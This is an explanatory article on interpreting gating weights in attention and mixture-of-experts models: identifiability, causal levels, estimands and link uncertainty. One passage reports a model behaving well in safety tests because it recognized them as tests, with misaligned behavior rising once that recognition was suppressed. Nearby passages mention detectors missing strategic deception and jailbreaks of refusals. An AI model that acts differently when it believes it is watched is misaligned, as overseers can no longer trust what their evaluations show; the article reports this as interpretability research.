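# When learned routing and gating weights support claims about the data

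## What gating weights are and what people conclude from them

A gating weight is a number that a neural network computes to set how much one of its components contributes to a combined output. Large language models contain many of them. In the attention layers, gating weights set how much each word contributes to the processing of another word. In a mixture-of-experts model, they also set how much each of many parallel sub-networks contributes, most of which get a weight of zero and do not run. Engineers built these mechanisms to make models more accurate or cheaper to run, but people also cite the weights as evidence of why a model gave an answer, or even of how the real-world process that produced the data works. They do so because a gating weight seems to have an obvious meaning, while most numbers inside a neural network mean nothing to a human reader.

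In this field, "weight" usually means a parameter, a number that training adjusts and that then stays fixed. The network instead computes a gating weight afresh for each input, using a function that training has fixed. The same word can therefore get a gating weight of 0.6 in one sentence and 0.02 in the next, even though the network hasn't changed.

### The general form

All the mechanisms in question share one formula:

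$$y(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f_i(x)$ is the output of component $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is its gating weight. The network first computes a score $s_i$ for each component, which can be any number. A fixed rule then turns the scores into weights, most often the softmax:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to one.

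Suppose three components A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the components output the numbers 10, 4 and −2, the combined output is about 7.5. If A's score drops to 1, C's weight rises from 0.09 to 0.16, although nothing about C has changed. Softmax weights are relative, so a large one may only mean that the other components had low scores. A component's contribution also depends on its output. If A had output a number near zero, it would have added almost nothing to the combined output, even with a weight of 0.67.

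Some recent models use a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which maps each score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The scores 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and dividing each by their total gives 0.42, 0.35 and 0.24. The same scores therefore give A a share of 0.67 with softmax and 0.42 with the normalized sigmoid.

The formula predates current language models. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small networks together with a gate and reported that this split a vowel-recognition task into "appropriate subtasks". In the same period Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, wrote out the softmax-weighted sum and gave it a statistical interpretation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, applied the same form of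 weighted sum to the words of a sentence, and this became attention. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, made the gate over experts sparse, so that a layer could hold thousands of experts and run only a few. Later that year Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, the design underlying most current language models, in which only attention moves information between positions.

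### Attention over positions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and represents each one by a vector. Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. In the Transformer, learned matrices turn each position's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of those two vectors. A softmax over the scores gives the attention weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions at once:

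$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division keeps the scores from growing with the vectors' dimension, $d_k$. For random vectors whose entries have variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the softmax to an extreme where training almost stalls.

The weights that each position assigns always sum to one. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so later positions get zero weight. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1 whatever the text.

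A Transformer has many attention weights between two words, although people speak of "the" attention weight. The standard 2017 model had six encoder layers, each with eight attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism with their own matrices. The encoder alone therefore has 48 weights for every ordered pair of positions. Each weight applies to the vector at a position, and after the first layer that vector already contains information from other positions. In the 2014 translator, each word's vector also carried information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the neighbouring words.

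### Routing over experts

A mixture-of-experts layer takes one block of the network and replaces it with many parallel blocks, the experts. Each expert is usually an ordinary feed-forward network with its own parameters. A router, often a single learned matrix, scores all the experts for each token, and only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. With $T_k(x)$ for that set and $E_i$ for the experts:

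$$y = \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j \in T_k(x)} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

If A, B and C are experts and $k=2$, C is dropped, the softmax over A and B gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 8.4. Other models take the softmax over all the experts before dropping any. A and B then keep weights of 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to 0.91, and the output is 7.6. ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts*, note that both variants are common. They add that in the second, when the scores are nearly equal, most of the probability goes to experts that never run, which is enough to make the layer's output small. Whether routing weights sum to one therefore has to be checked for each model.

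*Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral, an open model with eight experts in each of 32 layers. It runs two experts per token, weighted by a softmax over those two, and uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on any one token. According to *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025), DeepSeek-V2 used a softmax gate and its successor, DeepSeek-V3, used a normalized sigmoid. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the router of Kimi K3, which has 896 experts in a layer and runs 16. The router ranks the experts by a sigmoid score plus a correction specific to each expert, but computes the weights of the chosen 16 from the sigmoid scores alone. An expert can therefore be chosen because of its correction and then receive a small weight. In such a model, ranking experts by how often they run can give a different order from ranking them by average weight.

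Kimi K3 also has two shared experts, which run for every token. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes such a layer as the unweighted sum of the shared experts plus the gated sum of the others. The shared experts have no gating weights, so a record of the routing leaves out what they contribute.

### Mixtures of adapters

An adapter is a small trained add-on to a network whose own parameters stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a frozen matrix $W$ of size $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$, the adapter is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, with $r$ very small. The layer then outputs $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, where the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adapter's contribution. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and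 $r=8$, the adapter has about 66,000 parameters, compared with the matrix's 16.8 million. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so a new adapter at first changes nothing.

Someone who wants one model to handle several tasks can give it several adapters and a gate. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAMoRA*, write the general form as

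$$Y = WX + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, B_i A_i X$$

Each gating weight multiplies a correction to the frozen layer. In the paper's own version, the adapters share a single $A$, and each adapter has a learned vector, its key. The gate computes the cosine similarity between $AX$ and every key, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights that sum to one. A second gate, a sigmoid that depends on the task, multiplies the whole sum of corrections by a number between 0 and 1. The frozen term $WX$ is never scaled down. If an adapter has a weight of 0.9 and the task gate is 0.1, its correction is multiplied by only 0.09, so someone who saw only the 0.9 would greatly overestimate the adapter's contribution.

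### What people read off the weights

The most familiar claim is that a word with a high weight produced the model's output. For example, a classifier labels a film review negative, the word "dull" has an attention weight of 0.6, and someone concludes that "dull" produced the label. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, state the principle without reservation, calling each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". The idea goes back to the translation work. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted their weights as a grid of English against French words and saw that the model had matched "zone" with "Area", skipping over "European" and "Economic", as French word order requires. Anyone who knows both languages can confirm that match, though the published grids covered only four sentences. There is no comparable way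 to check the weights in the film review, and researchers have disputed for years whether attention weights explain a model's outputs at all.

The typical claim about an expert is that it specializes in a subject, such as medicine. Shazeer and colleagues sorted the inputs of individual experts by gating weight and printed the top of the list for three out of 2,048. One list consisted largely of the word "a" in phrases like "plays a central", another of words for research and innovation. They concluded that experts become highly specialized, but the top of a list shows only an expert's most extreme inputs, which may be a small part of what it handles. Jiang and colleagues instead counted all the tokens, looking for experts in mathematics, biology or philosophy, and found no obvious pattern by topic. Physics-style papers in LaTeX, biology abstracts and philosophy texts went to Mixtral's experts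 in nearly the same proportions, while indentation in computer code went consistently to the same experts.

That result no longer holds for every model. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeated the count on a newer one and found that text from GitHub or ArXiv was strongly overrepresented in some experts' tokens, although it interprets the pattern across whole layers to mean that an expert typically covers various small, unrelated topics. Its measure is the share of an expert's tokens that come from a given source, divided by that source's share of all tokens. If medical text makes up 5% of all tokens and 20% of the tokens one expert receives, the ratio is 4, even though 80% of that expert's tokens are not medical.

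With mixtures, people usually infer what each component is good at from the weights it receives. *Self-MoE* (2024) combines expert modules for domains such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, and averages the router's weights over the tokens and layers of each benchmark. Knowledge tasks went mainly to the knowledge expert and coding tasks to the coding expert, which the paper says makes the system's decisions "interpretable and trustworthy". The experts do match the tasks, but an average weight of 0.6 can come from a steady 0.6 on every token or from full weight on six tokens in ten, and those patterns would suggest different things about what the task needs. Shi and colleagues go further and describe each adapter's key as representing what that adapter specializes in. They add a training term to align the key with that specialty, but the term compares the key with an average of the adapter's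 parameters and doesn't measure how well the adapter performs on any task.

The boldest claims are about what the data describes, beyond the model itself. For example, a biologist can train a Transformer on data from cells, with genes in place of words. If the position for one gene gives a large attention weight to the position for another, the biologist might conclude that the second gene regulates the first. That is a claim about chemistry in living cells, but the evidence for it is a number that the network uses to mix vectors.

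Training sets all of these weights by lowering a loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. A standard loss has no term for whether a weight picks out a cause, a topic or a regulator. Jacobs and Jordan's gate would carry such a meaning under their assumption that several distinct rules had generated the data, and that rule $i$ was picked for each input with probability $g_i$. On that assumption, $g_i$ estimates something about the phenomenon, the real-world process that produced the data. Training moves $g_i$ toward the probability that expert $i$ produced the observed target, given that target, because the gradient for each score is that probability minus the current $g_i$. In one of their simulations, the gate received the label of each object that a robot arm was carrying, but never its mass. The experts still divided the objects into mass categories such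 as light, medium and heavy. The experimenters could see that the division was right because they had set the masses themselves.

Large models seldom meet that assumption. He and colleagues call them typically misspecified, meaning that the true process is not among those the model can represent. Even small gates can divide the same data in more than one way. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, trained mixtures on ten vowels from 75 speakers. When the gate received the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position. When it received only the speaker's identity, they divided the speakers roughly into men, women and children. One expert took 84% of the men and another took 87% of the children. Both divisions exist in human speech, but the experimenters' choice of input determined which one appeared, since a gate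 that receives only the speaker's identity cannot sort by vowel. Engineering choices can have the same effect in current models. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports that in the image-and-text model Kimi-VL, switching off a correction that spreads tokens evenly over the experts cut the number of "vision-exclusive" experts from 144 to 53. Training only has to lower a loss, and the inputs and balancing rules help determine how the gate divides the data, so other conditions must hold before its weights count as evidence about the phenomenon.

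## State exactly what the weight is supposed to show

"Expert 12 handles legal text" is a typical conclusion from a router's choices, but it is unclear what would make this claim false. Suppose the router sends most legal text to expert 12, but the model predicts legal text just as well without that expert. Some readers would call the claim false, while others would say it only described where the tokens go.

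Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, found the same vagueness throughout interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They complained that its hypotheses lacked "concrete null and alternative outcomes". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many saliency methods drew nearly the same maps after experimenters replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that such maps look right because they emphasize edges, which people also notice.

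Researchers who make a claim about a gating weight need to decide what result would count against it, preferably before they look at the weights. That result depends on what the claim is about.

### Four targets for one sentence

The sentence about expert 12 can describe a single computation, the model's general behavior, a statistical pattern in the data, or a cause in the world.

| Target | What the sentence then means | What would refute it |
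|---|---|---|
| This one computation | Expert 12 changed the model's prediction of the next word at this point in this contract | Removing expert 12 here leaves the prediction as it was |
| The model's general behavior | Switching off expert 12 harms predictions on legal text more than on other text | The harm is no greater on legal text |
| A statistical pattern in the data | Legal text follows patterns of wording that other text doesn't | Legal and other texts have the same patterns |
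| A cause in the world | The demands of legal drafting make lawyers write in those patterns | Lawyers write the same way when those demands are absent |

One of the two claims about the model can be true while the other is false. For example, Expert 12 may matter for legal text on average but have made no difference for this contract.

The claims about the data and the world don't mention expert 12. They could be true even if the router routed legal text the same way as other text. Mixtral's routers sent biology abstracts and philosophy texts to the experts in nearly the same proportions, although the vocabularies of these texts differ. Inferring a pattern in the data from the routing requires a further argument that the router would not have sorted text this way unless the pattern existed.

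In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish model audit, which studies a model for its own sake, from scientific inference, which uses a model to learn about a phenomenon. An auditor distrusts the model and may examine any part of it, including parts that correspond to nothing outside the model, whereas a scientist has to trust the model enough to learn from it, and should do so only after several rounds of auditing. They complain that current methods often conflate the two goals, which is easy to do with a sentence like the one about expert 12.

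### Pearl's three levels

The evidence needed to support a claim also depends on whether the claim is causal. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first is about association, or whether A and B go together. The second is about intervention, or whether changing A changes B. The third is about counterfactuals, or whether B would have been different in a particular past case if A had been different. Evidence from one level generally isn't enough to answer a question at a higher level.

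Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to the inside of a language model. Their example is a model refusing a harmful request. Let $h$ be the vector some layer computes, and let $y$ record whether the model refuses.

- **Association.** The question is whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, meaning that knowing $h$ changes the probability of refusal. If so, an observer can predict refusals from this layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes them, because something in an earlier layer might influence both $h$ and the refusal.
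- **Intervention.** Experimenters overwrite $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compare $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. If the two differ, changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. Other layers may have the same effect, so they haven't shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Nor do they know whether the edit will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
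- **Counterfactual.** A jailbreak succeeded on one particular prompt, and the question is which $\tilde h$ would have made the model refuse. The answer supports a claim about that run alone.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice, because they require a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes. Gating weights show this difficulty, even though anyone can rerun a prompt through a neural network with one number altered. Take again the components A, B and C with weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, outputs of 10, 4 and −2, and a combined output of about 7.5. Deleting A's term and leaving the other weights alone gives 0.8. Dropping A before the softmax raises the weights of B and C to 0.73 and 0.27, and gives 2.4. Both are correct answers to what the output would have been without A, so anyone asking that question has to specify how A is removed.

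In this scheme, inspecting attention weights or counting the tokens a router sends to each expert gives evidence of association only, though people often use the token counts as causal evidence.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. The wording could suggest a higher level than the method supported in 53.5% of cases, or 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". They counted "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can extract the information. Language models classified the claims, with limited human checking and only moderate agreement, so the percentages are rough. A badly worded finding can also still be correct. But "handles" is at least as ambiguous as "encodes", and a reader could read it as a claim at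 any of the three levels.

### Estimands and equivalence classes

A researcher who has chosen a level still needs to choose an estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question. At the level of association, the candidates for expert 12 include the share of legal tokens that go to it and the share of its tokens that are legal. Suppose legal text makes up 2% of all tokens, and expert 12 receives 10% of all tokens, including 60% of the legal ones. Then only 12% of its tokens are legal. A researcher would probably accept the claim based on the first measure and reject it based on the second.

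For the claim about the model's general behavior, a suitable estimand compares two increases in the model's average prediction error $L$ when experimenters switch expert 12 off:

$$\tau = \left(L^{\text{off}}_{\text{legal}} - L^{\text{on}}_{\text{legal}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{off}}_{\text{other}} - L^{\text{on}}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

The claim predicts that $\tau$ is greater than zero. If switching off expert 12 harms performance equally on all text, $\tau$ is zero and the claim is false, no matter how many legal tokens the expert receives.

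Even an exact measurement can be consistent with several explanations. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished with the available tests. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetized. You can't tell which one it is by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis that fits the evidence. For some mixture models, there are theorems about whether the weights can be determined from the data.

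*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalence class of labels for a neuron whose activity makes a model translate "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el". In the paper's imaginary training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, so the neuron could represent either concept. If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which would be a bias. If it represents "male", the model is just expressing the person's gender. More data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the two labels, but sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs could.

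Expert 12 has the same problem. Legal text is usually formal, so the expert's record on ordinary documents may fit "legal text" and "formal prose" equally well.

### Whether a single parameter stands for anything

In many traditional scientific models, researchers can read claims about the phenomenon directly from the parameters. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a model elementwise representational, meaning that every variable, relation and parameter stands for something in the phenomenon. In their example, a researcher named Laura studies how language skills relate to mathematical skills in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. She fits a straight line:

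$$\hat m(x_p) = 10.46 + 0.77\,x_p$$

Here $x_p$ is a student's grade in Portuguese minus the average grade, 12.55. The 10.46 is the predicted mathematics grade of a student who is average in Portuguese, and each further point in Portuguese raises the prediction by 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). Laura can conclude that the two skills are strongly related, provided her assumptions hold, including that the relationship is linear.

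She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the recorded attributes of the students. It predicts new students' grades much better than the line does, with a mean squared error of 8.9 compared with 16.0, but none of its parameters can be interpreted the way the 0.77 can. A large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on the other weights.

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend learning from the behavior of the whole network. The best possible predictor under squared error gives the expected mathematics grade for a student with attributes $X$, so $m(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. Laura wants the expected grade given the Portuguese grade $X_p$ alone. She can get it by averaging the predictions over students who share that grade:

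$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}[\,m(X) \mid X_p\,]$$

The equation is exact for the best possible predictor and approximate for a real network that comes close to it. In Laura's results, the mathematics grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. Few students fall outside that range, and the confidence intervals outside it are wide. To include the network's error in the intervals, she must also assume that training would on average produce the best predictor, an assumption she can't test.

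Laura started with a question about students and checked that a perfect predictor would let her answer it. Only then did she decide what to calculate, how to estimate it and how to measure the estimate's uncertainty. People who interpret gating weights usually start with a number and then look for a question it might answer. Someone testing the claim that legal text has its own patterns could follow Laura's order and ask how much worse next-word predictions are without the information that a text is legal. That calculation wouldn't use the router's weights.

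Engineers designed a gating weight to multiply one component's output in a sum. If all the outputs and the other weights stay fixed, raising that weight by 0.1 adds a tenth of the component's output to the sum. No such simple rule describes how a single parameter in Laura's network affects the predicted grade. But the rule for gating weights only covers a single computation, up to the output of that layer. Later layers can amplify or cancel the component's contribution, so even finding the weight's effect on the model's answer takes a further test.

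A share of a sum also needn't correspond to a share of anything in the world. Jacobs and Jordan's gate estimates a property of the phenomenon if, as they assumed, several distinct rules generated the data. Laura's 0.77 depends on a similar assumption. She chose her categories using what she knew about students, whereas a router's categories are whichever ones lowered the loss during training.

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that researchers can match single elements of a network with concepts. Elements often respond to several unrelated things, and changing them generally doesn't affect predictions the way the supposed concept would. Much of that evidence comes from individual neurons in image networks, so it doesn't rule out a gate that does represent something. But showing that a gate does so requires evidence about how the data arose, because the formula is the same whether or not the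 gate represents anything.

### Link uncertainty

A real pattern in the data may still have many possible causes. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2020), uses the term link uncertainty for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. An early example is Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation, which uses two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves when more than 70% of its neighbors are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow every step of this model, but at first it showed only that such preferences *could* produce segregation. Many years later, studies of real populations provided limited evidence that these preferences are an actual cause.

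Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One recognizes melanoma in photographs of skin. Because doctors already know how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another network, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. That explanation suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

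The third network used photographs from dating sites to identify people's sexual orientation. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly picked which of two people identified as gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also relied on grooming and on conventions for dating pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

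For Sullivan, the three differ in their evidence from outside the model. Looking inside a model can expose a bad proxy, such as a classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow behind them, but it can't supply that outside evidence. The claim about lawyers would therefore lack support even if we understood the router perfectly. Sullivan's later *Do ML models represent their targets?* argues that machine-learning models can succeed in science without resembling their targets, as highly idealized toy models do.

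Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks this comparison misplaces the problem. On this view, a machine-learning model is already grounded in data, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies it has found, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". That seems a better description of the dating-site case, where the network did find a relationship between photographs and what people said about themselves, but it was unclear what produced that relationship. It also gives more credit to claims about patterns in the data.

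Under both accounts, claims about causes need further evidence, which more accurate predictions may not provide. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that when a model has many variables that stand in for the quantities of interest, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same observations. Experiments on the model don't solve the problem either, because, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a cause of the model's prediction need not be a cause in the phenomenon. Switching off expert 12 can show what the model relies on when it predicts legal text, but not why lawyers write that way. Observational data can sometimes answer a causal question, but only with assumptions about what causes what, which the model doesn't provide.

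### When a working proxy is enough

Some uses of gating weights don't require a causal interpretation. A law firm that wants to sort its documents may not care why expert 12's weights separate contracts from emails, as long as they do so on documents that nobody used to develop the method.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defends a similar attitude for safety research. Its interpretability team now measures progress by success on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal, instead of aiming for a complete account of how networks work. The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behavior in tests by its developer, Anthropic. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well because it recognized them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the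 model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model.

That success still depended on causal evidence, since subtracting a vector is an intervention, but the researchers didn't need an account of the mechanism. Even so, Google DeepMind says a core difficulty in such work is verifying that the behavior comes from awareness of the test and isn't a side effect of the edit. Both explanations fit the same evidence, so separating them takes a further experiment.

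Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. A Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions like "I should lie now", which could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends testing on different kinds of data.

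The remaining disagreement is mostly about method. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their assumptions first so that they can predict where a method will fail. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework's predictions in advance. Google DeepMind expects to learn faster by trying simple methods on real problems and seeing where they fail.

The law firm can reasonably take the pragmatic approach while new documents resemble the ones it tested, especially if someone checks a sample. But if expert 12 responds to formal prose, it could have passed every earlier test and still miss nearly everything when the firm uses the same weights to look for agreements that employees disguised as casual emails.

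## Check whether the data could determine the weights at all

Even a precisely stated claim about the data is unsafe if it rests on gating weights and a model with quite different weights would fit the data equally well. Anyone can record the weights that a trained model computes, but in that case training might just as easily have produced other weights and the same predictions.

### One function, two dominant experts

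Take a layer with two experts, Low and High, which output the constants 2 and 6 whatever the input. The targets lie between 2.4 and 3.6. If $g$ is High's weight, the layer outputs

$$y = 2(1-g) + 6g = 2 + 4g$$

so $g$ has to run from 0.1 to 0.4, and Low dominates on every input. Now let Low output 0 and High output 4. The layer outputs $4g$, and it computes exactly the same function if $g$ runs from 0.6 to 0.9. High now dominates on every input. More data of the same kind can't favor either model, because their predictions never differ.

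Some claims still hold after the change. If Low outputs $a$ and High outputs $b$, then $g = (y-a)/(b-a)$, so High's weight rises with the target for any $a$ up to 2.4 and any $b$ from 3.6. But the level of the weight and the size of its changes depend on $a$ and $b$. With outputs of 0 and 10, High's weight only runs from 0.24 to 0.36.

The example assumes a flexible gate. If the gate's score had to be a linear function of one input feature, $g$ would follow an S-shaped logistic curve between 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to that curve doesn't produce another logistic curve between 0 and 1, so this gate couldn't fit both versions. The example also assumes that the data show only the weighted average. If each target instead came from a single expert, the data would consist of 2s and 6s in one case and 0s and 4s in the other, which would be easy to distinguish. Most theorems that guarantee unique weights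 rely on restrictions like these.

### Changes that leave the output alone

Adding the same number to every softmax score doesn't change the weights. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because the exponential turns the added 10 into a common factor that cancels in the division. The added number can vary with the input. *On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) removes this freedom by setting one expert's gate parameters to zero, so that every other score is measured relative to that expert. Without such a convention, a raw router score of 12 can be interpreted only relative to the other experts' scores. With a normalized sigmoid gate, by contrast, adding 1 to scores of 2, 1 and 0 changes the weights from 0.42, 0.35 and 0.24 to 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29.

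Swapping two experts' parameters, along with their router scores, also leaves the output unchanged. The eight experts in a Mixtral layer can be ordered in 40,320 equivalent ways, so a label like "expert 3" identifies nothing outside one trained model.

If a layer contains two copies of an expert, only their total weight affects the output. One expert with a weight of 0.6 is equivalent to two copies with 0.3 each, or to copies with 0.59 and 0.01. An expert can therefore look negligible although the function it computes matters more than any other in the layer. (The equivalence is exact when every expert runs. When the router picks only a few, the copy takes up a place that another expert would have had.)

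Finally, a change in a component's weight can be offset by a change in the size of its output. The components A, B and C had weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and outputs of 10, 4 and −2. Suppose A's output doubles to 20 and its weight halves. B and C take up the freed weight, so their weights roughly double, and their outputs shrink to about 2 and −1. The combined output is still about 7.5, but B now has the largest weight, 0.49. For this to happen across many inputs, the components must be flexible enough to rescale their outputs by a factor that changes from input to input.

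Multiplying each weight by its component's output gives a measure that this last trade doesn't affect, but it doesn't solve the problem of Low and High. For a target of 3, the experts that output 2 and 6 contribute 1.5 each, while those that output 0 and 4 contribute 0 and 3.

### Attention weights in long texts

Attention weights can also change without changing a head's output, and this freedom grows with the length of the text. Suppose a head's value vectors have only one entry, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, but so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token gets the most weight in the first case and the least in the second. The output stays the same because the middle token's value is the average of the other two, so weight taken from it can be split equally between them.

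Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when this happens. Let $a$ be the weights that one position gives to the $d_s$ tokens of a text, and let $T$ be a matrix with one row per token, containing its value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A change $\tilde a$ to the weights has no effect on the output, and leaves a valid set of weights, if

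$$\tilde a\,T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde a_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j.$$

The changes that satisfy $\tilde a\,T = 0$ form the null space of $T$. The rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$, the length of a value vector, so the two equations leave at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can move. A softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough step in any of those directions keeps them positive, so the weights are not unique if $d_s > d_v + 1$. In the language model BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 directions. In a model that generates text, $d_s$ counts only the tokens up to the position whose weights are being computed.

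Brunner and colleagues also subtracted the null-space part from BERT's attention weights and called the rest effective attention. They compared the two on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. Raw and effective attention were identical for texts under 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on a marker that separates sentences. This peak was absent from effective attention, so anyone interpreting it would have been explaining something that didn't affect the output.

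Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that alternative weights only count if the attention head could have produced them. The head's scores are products of queries and keys, so the matrix of scores for the whole text has a rank of at most $d_k$, the length of a key. The earlier proof ignored this limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than people had thought, but still often not unique.

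Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a different projection, which picks a single set of weights and keeps their sum at one. It can produce negative weights, although they say it never does. For the values 1, 2 and 3, it turns weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 into about 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. In any case, a rule that picks one of many equivalent sets makes the weights unique by convention and adds no evidence that the data favored that set.

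### When a mixture is identifiable

There are also positive results, mostly from statistics. In a finite mixture, each observation comes from one of several component distributions, chosen with fixed probabilities. Yakowitz and Spragins proved in 1968 that such a mixture has a unique set of components and weights, apart from their order, exactly when the family of components is linearly independent, meaning that no component equals a weighted sum of others, even with negative weights. *Identifiability of finite mixtures of elliptical distributions* restates this condition.

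Yakowitz noted in a follow-up that Gaussian and Poisson distributions have unique mixtures, but uniform and binomial ones don't. For example, numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2 could come from one uniform component with a weight of 1, or from two, covering 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, with weights of 0.5 each.

In a mixture of experts, the weights depend on the input. Under the 1968 theorem, the data can determine the weights at each input separately, but the components must then be matched across inputs. Suppose two experts are straight lines with equal weights. At input 0 the targets cluster around 1 and 3, and at input 1 around 2 and 6. The lines might go from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 6, or from 1 to 6 and from 3 to 2. Data at input 2 would distinguish these cases, because the clusters would be at 3 and 9 in the first case and at 11 and 1 in the second.

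Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner (1999) gave conditions under which the whole mixture of experts is identifiable, and *Shifted asymmetric Laplace mixtures of experts* (2026) applies them to a new type of expert. The experts must have a fixed order, which rules out swaps. One expert's gate parameters must be zero, which rules out added constants. No two experts may be the same. If the model has $K$ experts, any $2K$ different experts from the chosen family must be linearly independent, because the proof compares two such models. *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (2023) extends the result to routers that run only the top few experts, for Gaussian experts.

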